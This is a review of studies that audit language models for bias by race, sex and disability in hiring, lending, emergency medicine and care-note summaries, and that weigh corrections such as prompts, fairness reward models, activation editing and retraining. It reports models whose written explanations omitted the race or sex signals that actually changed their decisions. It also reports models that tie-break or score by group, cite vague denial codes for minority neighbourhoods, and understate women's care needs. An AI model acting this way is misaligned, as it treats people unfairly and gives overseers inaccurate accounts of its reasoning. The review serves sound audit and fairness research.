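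On software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of ties and GPT-5 in 98%, while Gemma 3 12B abstained in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. The rate also depends on the job. GPT-5 abstained in 84% of ties for nurse practitioners.

When the models did break ties, they tended to do so against white men. With explicit signals, they preferred white men without justification in 14% of equal pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other three groups (white women, Black men and Black women). The same tilt appeared when the models could not abstain. It was negligible in GPT-5 but not in Claude Sonnet 4, even though Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest criterion validity of the nine models. For a business development job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed.

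Castleman's team suggest that training meant to remove bias may have gone too far, so that signals of race and sex now override relevant qualifications. Their results support only part of this. When one candidate was better qualified, models wrongly favoured the weaker one at similar rates across races and sexes. Group membership seems to have worked mainly as a tie-breaker. This doesn't harm the employer, because both candidates are equally good, but it does harm the applicants who lose the ties. If twenty equally qualified people compete for the last four places on a shortlist, the tie-breaker decides who gets them.

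### The reversal between 2023 and 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a much larger audit that tested only whether a candidate's name changes the model's answer. It used 6,006 entry-level US job postings and four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each of fourteen models acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to each candidate separately.

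GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, produced a yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white-coded names than for Black-coded names. That gap is larger than the 1.6 points that the economists Kline, Rose and Walters measured by sending fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

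The pattern by sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve other models with results, ten favoured women and two showed no gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest difference, at 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first pushed their models past neutrality and then brought them back as their methods matured. OpenAI's models are consistent with this, favouring white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, with no clear gap in GPT-5.4-mini in 2026. But the panel has only one model from 2023, and its newest model, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, favours Black names by 1.60 points. A safer conclusion is that the direction of the gap varies from model to model, and that results from an old audit are a poor guide to a new model.

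### What a gap of zero can hide

The name can make a difference even when the gap is near zero, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In most pairs, a model gives both candidates the same answer, which adds nothing to the gap. In the remaining pairs, called discordant pairs, one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. The gap is the difference between the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, divided by the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12%.

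| Model | Yes only to the white name | Yes only to the Black name | Gap in points (+ favours white names) | Discordant pairs as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |

Changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes almost cancelled out, so it has no significant gap. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap in favour of Black names but changed its answer in far fewer pairs. An applicant who wants to be judged on her record might reasonably prefer Gemma, even though a regulator who looks only at the gap would prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

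The researchers used McNemar's test, which asks whether the two kinds of discordant pair are more uneven than chance would produce. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above about 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo scores about 186 and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.6. By design, the test ignores the pairs in which both candidates got the same answer, and a model whose many changes cancel out will pass it.

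The cause of the discordant pairs in GPT-5.4-mini is unclear. Random sampling is not the explanation, because the models were set to always give their most probable answer. Some candidates may have been so close to the line between yes and no that any change of name changed the answer. Comparing two white names or two Black names would have shown how often that happens, but the audit did not do this. In Seshadri and colleagues' test, typing errors could have a similar effect. Such fragility is a defect in a screening tool even if it is unrelated to race.

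### Does the reversal prove overcorrection?

The reversal would count as an overcorrection if fairness corrections caused it. The Gao audit cannot show whether they did, because the models it compares differ in size, training text and much else besides fairness training. It also cannot show that the newer models give worse advice, because the two candidates in each pair are identical and neither is the right answer.

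Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had already found, in *Auditing large language models*, that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suggested that the cause might be post-training, also called alignment, which follows a model's first phase of training and is when developers make many of their fairness corrections.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They compared ten matched pairs of models. The two models in each pair shared an architecture, but only one had been post-trained. The models judged candidates for jobs in 177 US occupations. Each profile listed the candidate's qualifications as numbers and explicitly listed traits such as being female, Black or disabled, so the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to each fact.

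With post-training, women's advantage over otherwise identical men grew from roughly 3% to 13%, and Black candidates' advantage over otherwise identical white candidates grew from about 2% to 10%. Disabled candidates' disadvantage also grew, from about 3% to 8%. (The researchers report these changes on a logarithmic scale, converted here to percentages.) Across all twenty post-trained models in the study, women's advantage was about as large as that of an extra year of education.

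This is good evidence that post-training causes the tilt, but post-training also made the models far better at the task. Before it, they hardly responded to qualifications at all, and a model that barely responds to a résumé has little opportunity to discriminate. Afterwards, they gave each qualification between 3.4 and 4.5 times as much weight. The weight on being female grew about fivefold (an increase of 396%), so relative to qualifications it rose by roughly 10% to 50%. The weight on disability grew about two and a half times, so relative to qualifications it fell. A developer who dropped post-training to remove the tilt would also lose most of what makes the model useful to a recruiter.

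Post-training includes much more than fairness corrections, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The closest evidence of a link comes from the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. In the safety part of that data, examples that argue for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. Disability was also the group that post-training helped least. This fits the idea that such examples lead a model to favour the groups they mention, but the evidence covers only three groups and one family of models. Testing the idea would require retraining a model without those examples.

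There is fairly strong evidence that many current models favour women and Black candidates when qualifications are equal, and that post-training produces much of this preference. The evidence that fairness corrections in particular are responsible is weaker. Hardly any evidence yet shows that the preference makes models choose less able people. It could in principle, since a model that gives women the equivalent of an extra year's education should sometimes prefer a woman to a slightly better qualified man. Castleman's unequal pairs were well suited to detecting this effect, but the error rates there were similar across groups.

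For comparison with human recruiters, Wang, Shen and Thaler collected results from experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The models favoured Black candidates by 9% and penalised disabled ones by 6%. An employer who replaced biased recruiters with such a model might well reduce unfair treatment overall, but would introduce some in favour of Black candidates. The human figures come from separate studies, often with subtler signals of race or disability, so they are only roughly comparable with the models' figures.

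### How the question changes the answer

The size of the tilt depends a good deal on how the tester asks the question. Rozado (2026) had twenty models choose between pairs of people in 24 situations for *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. In twelve situations the chosen person got something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a transplant, and in the other twelve they faced a loss such as redundancy or eviction.

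The documents about the two people differed, so one person might have had the better case. To control for this, Rozado showed each pair to the model twice and swapped the sexes the second time. A model that ignored sex would pick the same document both times, choosing a man once and a woman once. Across almost 24,000 decisions about desirable outcomes, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. This implies that in at least one pair in eight, they chose the woman both times.

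Removing the line that stated each person's sex but keeping the names reduced the figure to 54.1%. The difference between the sexes was not significant in the two medical situations. It was also small when being chosen was a bad outcome, with the models picking men 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny and disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit label.

The models' preference for women appeared almost entirely in decisions that gave people something good, such as promotions. A general preference would also have made the models less likely to choose women for layoffs. This pattern is hard to explain with any simple account of how the training works, and an employer who audits a model's promotion decisions learns little about how the same model would choose people to lay off.

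The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their sex. The models chose the person listed first in 57.2% of the decisions about desirable outcomes. Nobody trains models to favour the first name on a list, so a model can treat people unequally without being trained to. A tester who always listed the woman first would find a large bias towards women that had nothing to do with sex.

Models may be more even-handed when they assess one person at a time. An earlier study that Rozado describes found that models preferred women in side-by-side comparisons but came closer to parity when they rated résumés individually. The Gao audit also presented candidates one by one, and the small gaps it found are consistent with this. An employer should therefore test a model the way its recruiters will use it, because even small changes to the surrounding instructions can alter the result.

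### When the average hides opposite gaps

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, seems to contradict all this. It found an average gap between men and women close to zero, and in some occupations the models penalised women. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, had registered the design in advance, including a comparison of prompts that identified the applicant as a woman, identified the applicant as a man, or didn't mention sex.

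The experiment followed two steps that now often happen in sequence: a model writes an applicant's résumé, and a model then scores it. The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the paper, lists the six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1.

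In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, women had an advantage of about the same size. These gaps nearly cancel out when averaged over all occupations, so a model can look fair on average while being unfair in every occupation. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting on work that was not his own, said in an interview for SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this could explain why earlier studies contradicted one another.

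Even a difference of 2.7% can change who is selected, because screening turns scores into a yes or a no and many applicants score close to the cut-off. In a simulation of the first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass.

The bias entered at both steps, writing and scoring. When writing for women, the models more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a program the researchers trained could tell with 81% accuracy whether the model had been writing for a man or a woman, even after they had removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex. Deleting an applicant's name before scoring would therefore not remove that difference. In the scoring step,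 models could give the same document a different score when the researchers changed only the stated sex.

Pay advice showed a similar pattern. The models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000, and up to about $186 less in occupations where the real pay gap is large. When names were the only signal, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to suggest more. An applicant who asked a model what salary to request could not know that it had given a man a higher figure.

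Researchers deliberately produced a measurable overcorrection by telling the models to favour women. This raised women's scores by more than 20%, in every kind of occupation, including those where women already had an advantage. The increase was about seven times the size of the original bias. Asking the models to be neutral about gender changed little. A sensible employer would not use such a crude instruction to favour women, but the result shows how badly a correction can overshoot when nobody has measured the bias it is meant to correct.

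These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Wang, Shen and Thaler, who found that every post-trained model favoured women and that women's advantage grew mainly with an occupation's pay. The materials may explain part of the difference. The profiles in that study listed measured qualifications, while the résumés in *Automating inequality?* were written by models that could invent a stereotyped career. Giving those models detailed facts about education and experience reduced the differences in what they wrote, but the bias in scoring remained. Until somebody runs both designs on the same models, an employer cannot assume that its tool favours either sex. The employer has to check each occupation separately, and a firm that hires only a few people in each will struggle to find enough cases.

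Real hiring data support testing each job separately. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor's screening algorithms. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the results met the US legal standard for a harmful disparity. Earlier work that pooled a vendor's data had found little such disparity. The experiments described above all use invented applicants, so this study provides rare evidence of how screening affects real people, though it does not show how today's language models would have treated them.

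### Emergency cases and care notes

In medicine, a paired test is harder to interpret because a patient's group should sometimes change the advice. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details: one with no personal description, and 31 with labels for race, income, housing, sexuality and similar characteristics. The researchers compared the answers with those for the unlabelled version and with doctors' judgments, which served as an approximate right answer.

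For some patients with LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often as the doctors' baseline justified. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health evaluation for patients labelled as Black or homeless. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, but often recommended basic tests or none for patients on low and middle incomes.

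A yes always benefits a job applicant, but more medical care does not always benefit a patient. An unneeded psychiatric assessment can be insulting and can delay treatment of the actual complaint. Failing to give a poor patient a needed scan is an error in the opposite direction. Counting the interventions each group received would mix up these errors, so the result is informative only with the doctors' baseline. That baseline is imperfect, since doctors disagree and homelessness can be a sound reason for keeping someone in hospital overnight. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why income should determine who needs a scan. The models date from before mid-2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

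A model can also treat groups differently without recommending anything. Social workers in England use language models to summarise long case notes, and the summary may influence how much help a person gets. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the records of 617 older people from a London council, made a second version of each with the sex changed, and had several models summarise both versions.

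Google's Gemma produced the largest differences between the two versions. It wrote more about men's physical and mental health problems and described them more directly, and it more often played down women's needs. For the same 84-year-old living alone, it might describe a man's complex medical history and poor mobility but say a woman was independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3, which came out the same year, showed no such differences. Learning from human writing therefore doesn't make the problem unavoidable, and a council could avoid much of it by choosing a different model.

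This is a failure of fidelity, even though every sentence in both summaries might be true, because the notes support only one account of how much help the person needs and the model gave two. Rickman did not observe whether women received less care as a result, which would depend on how closely social workers read the original notes. The comparison alone also can't show which summary is wrong. Gemma might have understated the woman's needs or exaggerated the man's, and a correction that only made the summaries alike could result in either version. Someone has to check what each summary left out of the notes to choose between them.

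## Choosing a correction and measuring its cost

A developer or employer who finds a bias can correct it with a change as small as adding a sentence to the prompt or as large as retraining the model. After any correction, they need to repeat their tests of both accuracy and group gaps, because a correction can close a gap by making the model give everybody the same answer, even when that answer is wrong for some people.

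### Telling the model not to discriminate

Much of the early optimism about prompts came from Anthropic. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write yes-or-no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole. Yes was always the favorable answer for the person concerned. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and put all 9,450 versions to Claude 2.0.

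They compared each group with white men aged 60, using the log odds of a yes:

discrimination score = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the group − ln(p/(1 − p)) for white men aged 60

Here p is the probability of a yes from the model. If 60-year-old white men have a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1.0 means the group being compared has a 73% chance. Without correction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The differences by race were much smaller when only a name indicated race.

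Tamkin and colleagues then added various sentences to the questions. Two worked especially well. In one, they told the model that discrimination is illegal. In the other, they told it that the personal details were included only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if they had been removed. Both brought the average score down to about 0.15, which turns a 50% chance into about 54%, and both reduced discrimination for as well as against the groups.

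The questions had no right answers, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. Instead, they compared the new decisions with the old ones and found a correlation of about 0.92. This rules out a model that has started to answer everything alike, but it's a weak measure of how much the corrections worsened decisions. If an added sentence cut everyone's chance of a yes by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though many people lost their loans. A correlation of 0.92 also leaves about 15% of the variation in the new answers unexplained by the old ones, and nobody knows whether those changes were improvements. Rewriting the questions in a different style, such as a more emotional one, moved the discrimination score about as much as the corrections did, an early warning that the score was sensitive to wording.

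### What happens to the prompt in real use

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias prompts on hiring decisions. The prompts kept the gaps close to zero when the model saw little more than a résumé, but they stopped working when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

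Adding Meta's description to the prompt widened the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, even though the anti-bias instructions were still there. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having these three models reason before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

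Reading the models' explanations would not have helped a recruiter spot the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

These models all have successors that may follow instructions better, but the newest test of anti-bias prompts also has mixed results. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 8,373 real mortgage applications to four small open models twice. The applicant's finances were identical both times, but one version placed the home in a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other in a mostly white one with a similar income level.

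No prompt narrowed the gap in denial rates for all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the same instruction slightly widened the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.1 to 4.6 points. A reminder of fair-lending law widened Qwen's gap more, to 6.8 points, and asking Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points.

The prompts also changed the reasons the models gave for denials, which a check of approval rates would have missed. The models had to choose from nine standard codes, such as too much debt, too little cash or "Other". Agarwal and colleagues made 60 comparisons, one per combination of model, state and minority group. The models cited "Other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 comparisons without an anti-bias prompt, and in 35 with the legal reminder. With the reminder, Qwen cited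 it in 68% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, against 42% for the matched white neighbourhoods. An applicant told that her debts are too high can pay some off or show that the figure is wrong, but one told only "Other" doesn't know what to change or dispute. US rules also require lenders to state specific reasons.

The experiment probably exaggerates how poorly prompts work, though it is hard to say by how much. The researchers sent their instructions in a format the models were not trained on, which can weaken an instruction's effect. The models also had no credit scores, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood than a lender's system would.

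Other kinds of request have done no better. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), asking for a brief rationale slightly increased hiring bias on average across 18 models, though results differed widely between models. Asking a model to correct its own answers can be worse, as in *Self-Debias* (2026), where Qwen3-8B lost 13.5 points on a mix of fairness and reasoning tests when it did this without special training. Debiasing prompts can also make a model overlook differences between groups that matter, as the tests of difference awareness showed.

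A prompt is still the natural first correction to try. It takes almost no effort to write, affects only one use, and anyone can remove it. But the employer has to test the whole prompt that recruiters will use, and retest it whenever somebody edits the company description.

### Giving fairer reasoning more votes

If a single answer is unreliable, a deployer can ask the model for many answers and give some more weight than others. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small second model to score the reasoning behind each answer.

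To make training examples, the researchers had four Llama models reason about 4,395 questions from BBQ, the stereotype test. Many BBQ questions give too little information to answer, which can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each of 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased, and the researchers trained the scoring model on these labels. The labels matched human labels 75% of the time, while the three researchers who did the human labelling agreed with one another 88% of the time.

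In use, the main model produces 32 separate lines of reasoning about a case, each ending in an answer. The scorer rates every step between 0 and 1, and the average for a line of reasoning is its score r. Each answer then gets a vote in proportion to

exp(r/τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how much fairness counts. In one of the paper's examples, two lines of reasoning about the same defendant scored 0.93 and 0.70. The first treated race as neutral and concluded that the defendant was low-risk, while the second cited race and concluded the opposite. At a temperature of 0.2 the first gets about 3.2 times as large a vote. Suppose that twelve lines of reasoning resembled the first and twenty resembled the second. A plain majority would call the defendant high-risk, but the weighted vote comes out at about 38 to 20 for low risk. At a temperature of 0.8 the first kind gets only 1.3 times the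 vote, and "high-risk" wins by 20 to 16.

Hall and colleagues tried the method on the court records behind the COMPAS dispute. It reduced the false-positive gap between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% and preserved accuracy. When they used it for moderating online comments, accuracy rose by about four points. One gap, between comments that mention Muslims and those that mention Christians, started at over sixty points and fell by more than ten, so much of it probably remained. A prompt asking for fair reasoning also narrowed some gaps, but it reduced accuracy considerably.

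The scorer also worked on reasoning from Mistral-7B, a model it had not been trained on. On the court records, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by more than ten points, but the gap in true positive rates was wider than under a plain majority vote. An employer who cared mainly about finding able people in both groups might consider the wider gap a failure.

The direct drawback is the extra computation. Two hundred applicants would require 6,400 lines of reasoning, plus the scoring. That may be practical for parole decisions, but it could be slow for a recruiter who wants ten names by noon.

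A more serious weakness is that the method can only penalise bias that appears in the text. The scorer sometimes gives lower scores to reasoning that mentions a stereotype and then sets it aside, and it can miss implicit bias. In one pair, an answer that relied on the defendant's race scored 0.7450, and one that mentioned race but decided on other grounds scored 0.7443. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested never mentioned race or sex, so a scorer of this kind would have found little to penalise. The method seems best suited to models whose written reasoning is openly biased, as it often was for the small models here. For a model whose bias is less explicit, only a paired test of the final decisions can show whether the scoring has reduced it.

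### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks tried a correction that does not depend on what the model writes. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations. Race and sex often correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers, so that moving along one direction makes a text "more female" as far as the model's later steps are concerned. The correction finds such a direction and removes the difference along it, in four steps:

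1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as people with typically white and typically Black names, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and rescale the list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find where each average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
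4. While the model reads a résumé, shift each activation v along u until it sits at the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the white average along the race direction is 3 and the Black average is 1, the correction moves every résumé to the midpoint, 2. A résumé at 2.6 moves down by 0.6, and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9. Later steps then receive the same value along that direction for both résumés, and the rest of each activation is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer and every word. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero, a simpler method, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

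The edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also removed bias on real résumés, although its directions came from short invented scenarios with explicit signals of race and sex. It helped even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse or from a school such as Georgetown or Emory.

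Karvonen and Marks tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after the edit. Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.10 percentage points, Gemma-2 27B's by 0.48, and Gemma-3 27B's by 1.11. Gemma-3 12B's score fell from 73.19% to 69.48%, or about 5% fewer correct answers. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

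Those figures are encouraging, but neither measures whether the edited model still picks the better candidate. A model could accept 20 of 200 applicants both before and after the edit, yet replace half of those 20 with weaker candidates. Running the edited model on Castleman's unequal pairs would settle this. Most employers also can't use the method, because it requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks could apply it to the open models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

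### When the erased attribute matters

A recruiter loses little useful information if a model cannot tell a man's résumé from a woman's, but a doctor might lose a lot, because sex affects how to read some blood tests. The edit shifts every text to the midpoint between the sexes even when sex is relevant, and Karvonen and Marks did not design it for such cases.

The closest evidence comes from *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), which studied two Gemma-2 models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature in the smaller model was active when hospital notes mentioned Black patients. It was also active for high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is more common among Black women, and for cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. When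 the researchers turned the feature up, the share of patients the model judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points. As in the hiring study, the model's explanations never mentioned race.

Switching the feature off worked well in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient who abused cocaine, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An anti-bias prompt reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%.

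Switching off race features hardly worked on more realistic tasks, such as judging from hospital notes whether a patient might have a given condition. Even switching off all the race features the researchers could find changed the models' leaning between yes and no by 2.9% at most. Prompting did better, and significantly reduced the difference between Black and white patients in four of five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to say yes for white patients than for Black patients.

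Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in real notes, race is spread through the model's activity and mixed up with medical concepts. A more thorough erasure might therefore remove information about blood pressure along with race. This is plausible, but they did not measure such a loss, and Karvonen and Marks edited their models much more heavily than they did. It is therefore unclear whether heavy editing would make a medical model fair, remove medical knowledge it needs, or do both. A hospital could check by testing the edited model on cases where sex or ancestry should change the answer. The edit applies only while the model runs, so a deployer could also use it for shortlisting staff and switch it off for reading blood tests.

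A correction aimed at one group can affect others as well. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four corrections to ten small models: a prompt, two ways of removing a direction from the activations, and direct changes to a few parameters. Each of the 160 runs targeted one kind of stereotype, about race, sex, religion or profession. They scored the results with StereoSet, in which a model compares a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one:

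score = share of items where a relevant sentence beats the irrelevant one × min(S, 100 − S)/50

S is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A model that makes sense 90% of the time and has an S of 60 scores 72. If a correction brings S to exactly 50 but the model makes sense only 70% of the time, the score falls to 70 even though the model no longer prefers stereotypes overall.

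The corrections significantly improved the targeted StereoSet score in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other kinds of stereotype got significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations. Corrections for race, for example, lowered the score for professions by 3.2 points on average. A recruiter can learn little about hiring decisions from these results, because the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer and critics have found many faulty items in StereoSet. The religion results are also noisy because that part has only 78 items. Even so, the overall findings are a good reason to run paired tests on age and religion after correcting for sex.

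### Retraining the model

Retraining can damage knowledge unrelated to fairness. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*. They further trained two small models, BERT-base and Llama-3.2-1B, on news passages with the gendered words swapped, so that a cardiologist who had been "he" became "she". For comparison, they trained other copies on the original passages and on passages with no gendered words.

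Swapping the words stopped the models from preferring stereotypes on StereoSet. But the swapped passages caused as much general forgetting as the originals, which the researchers measured by how well the models still predicted ordinary text. The more a model forgot, the worse it did at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

The passages without gendered words also brought the stereotype score to 50, even though they contained nothing about sex that could correct a stereotype. They then tended to push the score past 50, into the opposite stereotype. The copies of the model trained on these passages forgot the most. A model can therefore get a perfect fairness score partly because it has become worse at language. Liu and colleagues also tried the two usual remedies for forgetting. Adding more ordinary text made the forgetting worse, and penalising the model for drifting from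 its original predictions made little difference.

This account is convincing for the two models it covers, but they are tiny by current standards, and newer work suggests that larger models can avoid forgetting. A model trained with the *Self-Debias* method to revise its own reasoning scored 97.0 on BBQ and 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no loss on the reasoning tests. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) retrained diffusion language models, which fill in a passage in several passes instead of writing it word by word. The retraining reduced bias without a significant loss on MMLU or on a test of following instructions. A developer who sees a fairness score improve should still check unrelated tasks for forgetting. Retraining can also add bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training increased the weight that models gave to race, sex and disability.

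### Retraining on better information

In a study of homelessness services, one retrained model was more accurate and more even-handed than an older statistical method. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used records of 471 clients of an outreach charity to predict the best housing each person would reach by 2021: the street, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter, or permanent supported housing.

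They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, training it further on data from past clients whose outcomes they knew. Some versions also received a summary of the outreach workers' notes. The fairness measure below is the average distance between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, so 0 is best.

| Model | Accuracy | Average gap in true positive rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
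| Llama 70B, no further training | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B with note summaries | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Random forest (an older statistical method) | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Fine-tuning alone tripled the accuracy but made the average gap about six times as large. The data had roughly four men for every woman, and the model learned to predict men's outcomes better. Adding the summaries to the fine-tuned model removed most of the gap and reduced accuracy very little. This combination had higher accuracy and a smaller gap than the random forest.

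The untrained models in the first row have the smallest average gap, but they are useless because they tended to predict a shelter for nearly everyone. Giving nearly everyone the same answer leaves little room for differences between groups. Tamkin and colleagues had warned about this problem.

The test set was also very small. Lee and colleagues kept 15% of the clients for testing, which is about 71 people and perhaps 14 women, spread over four outcomes. The difference in accuracy between the two fine-tuned models is one client, and the difference in gaps could easily be luck. The results were also unstable. When the researchers also pointed the fine-tuned model with summaries to each client's earlier housing, the strongest single predictor, its accuracy stayed at 68.6% but the largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470.

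Even so, the study suggests giving the model more facts about each person, which the other corrections don't do. The summaries did this without telling the model to ignore anyone's sex or race, and the added facts may have made it less dependent on patterns learned mostly from men. The charity would still need to ask whether it wants accurate predictions of past placements, since landlords' discrimination helped determine who got housing.

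### Asking, answering conditionally or passing the case on

All these corrections assume that the model should give an answer, but sometimes the question leaves open what a good answer would be. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) gives the example of deciding which of two students should get a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need.

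The facts do not decide it. Someone has to say how much merit counts against need, for instance by choosing a weight α between 0 and 1:

value = α × grades + (1 − α) × need

Suppose Student A scores 0.95 for grades and 0.5 for moderate need, and Student B scores 0.87 and 1. Student A then wins only if α is above 0.86. If moderate need counts as 0.9 instead, A wins whenever α is above 0.56. So when α is between 0.56 and 0.86, the choice of scale for need decides who gets the scholarship.

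Venugopal argues that a model faced with such a question cannot be correct, neutral and decisive at once. He calls an answer correct if it follows from the facts given, and neutral if the model adds no preference of its own. A model that names a student has supplied a criterion that nobody gave it, while one that declines does not help someone who needs a name. Saying that the students are equally deserving would not be correct either, because the facts do not support that claim.

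He offers this as a conjecture, and much of it follows directly from his strict definitions. Because he defines a "neutral" model as one that never chooses without a stated criterion, a neutral model cannot choose when none is given. He also counts any unstated preference as "bias", even a harmless one for high grades. The argument is useful mainly because it shows where a preference between groups can enter unnoticed. An employer who asks for "the best candidate" without saying what counts leaves the model to choose the criterion, and when candidates are close, models have sometimes used race or sex.

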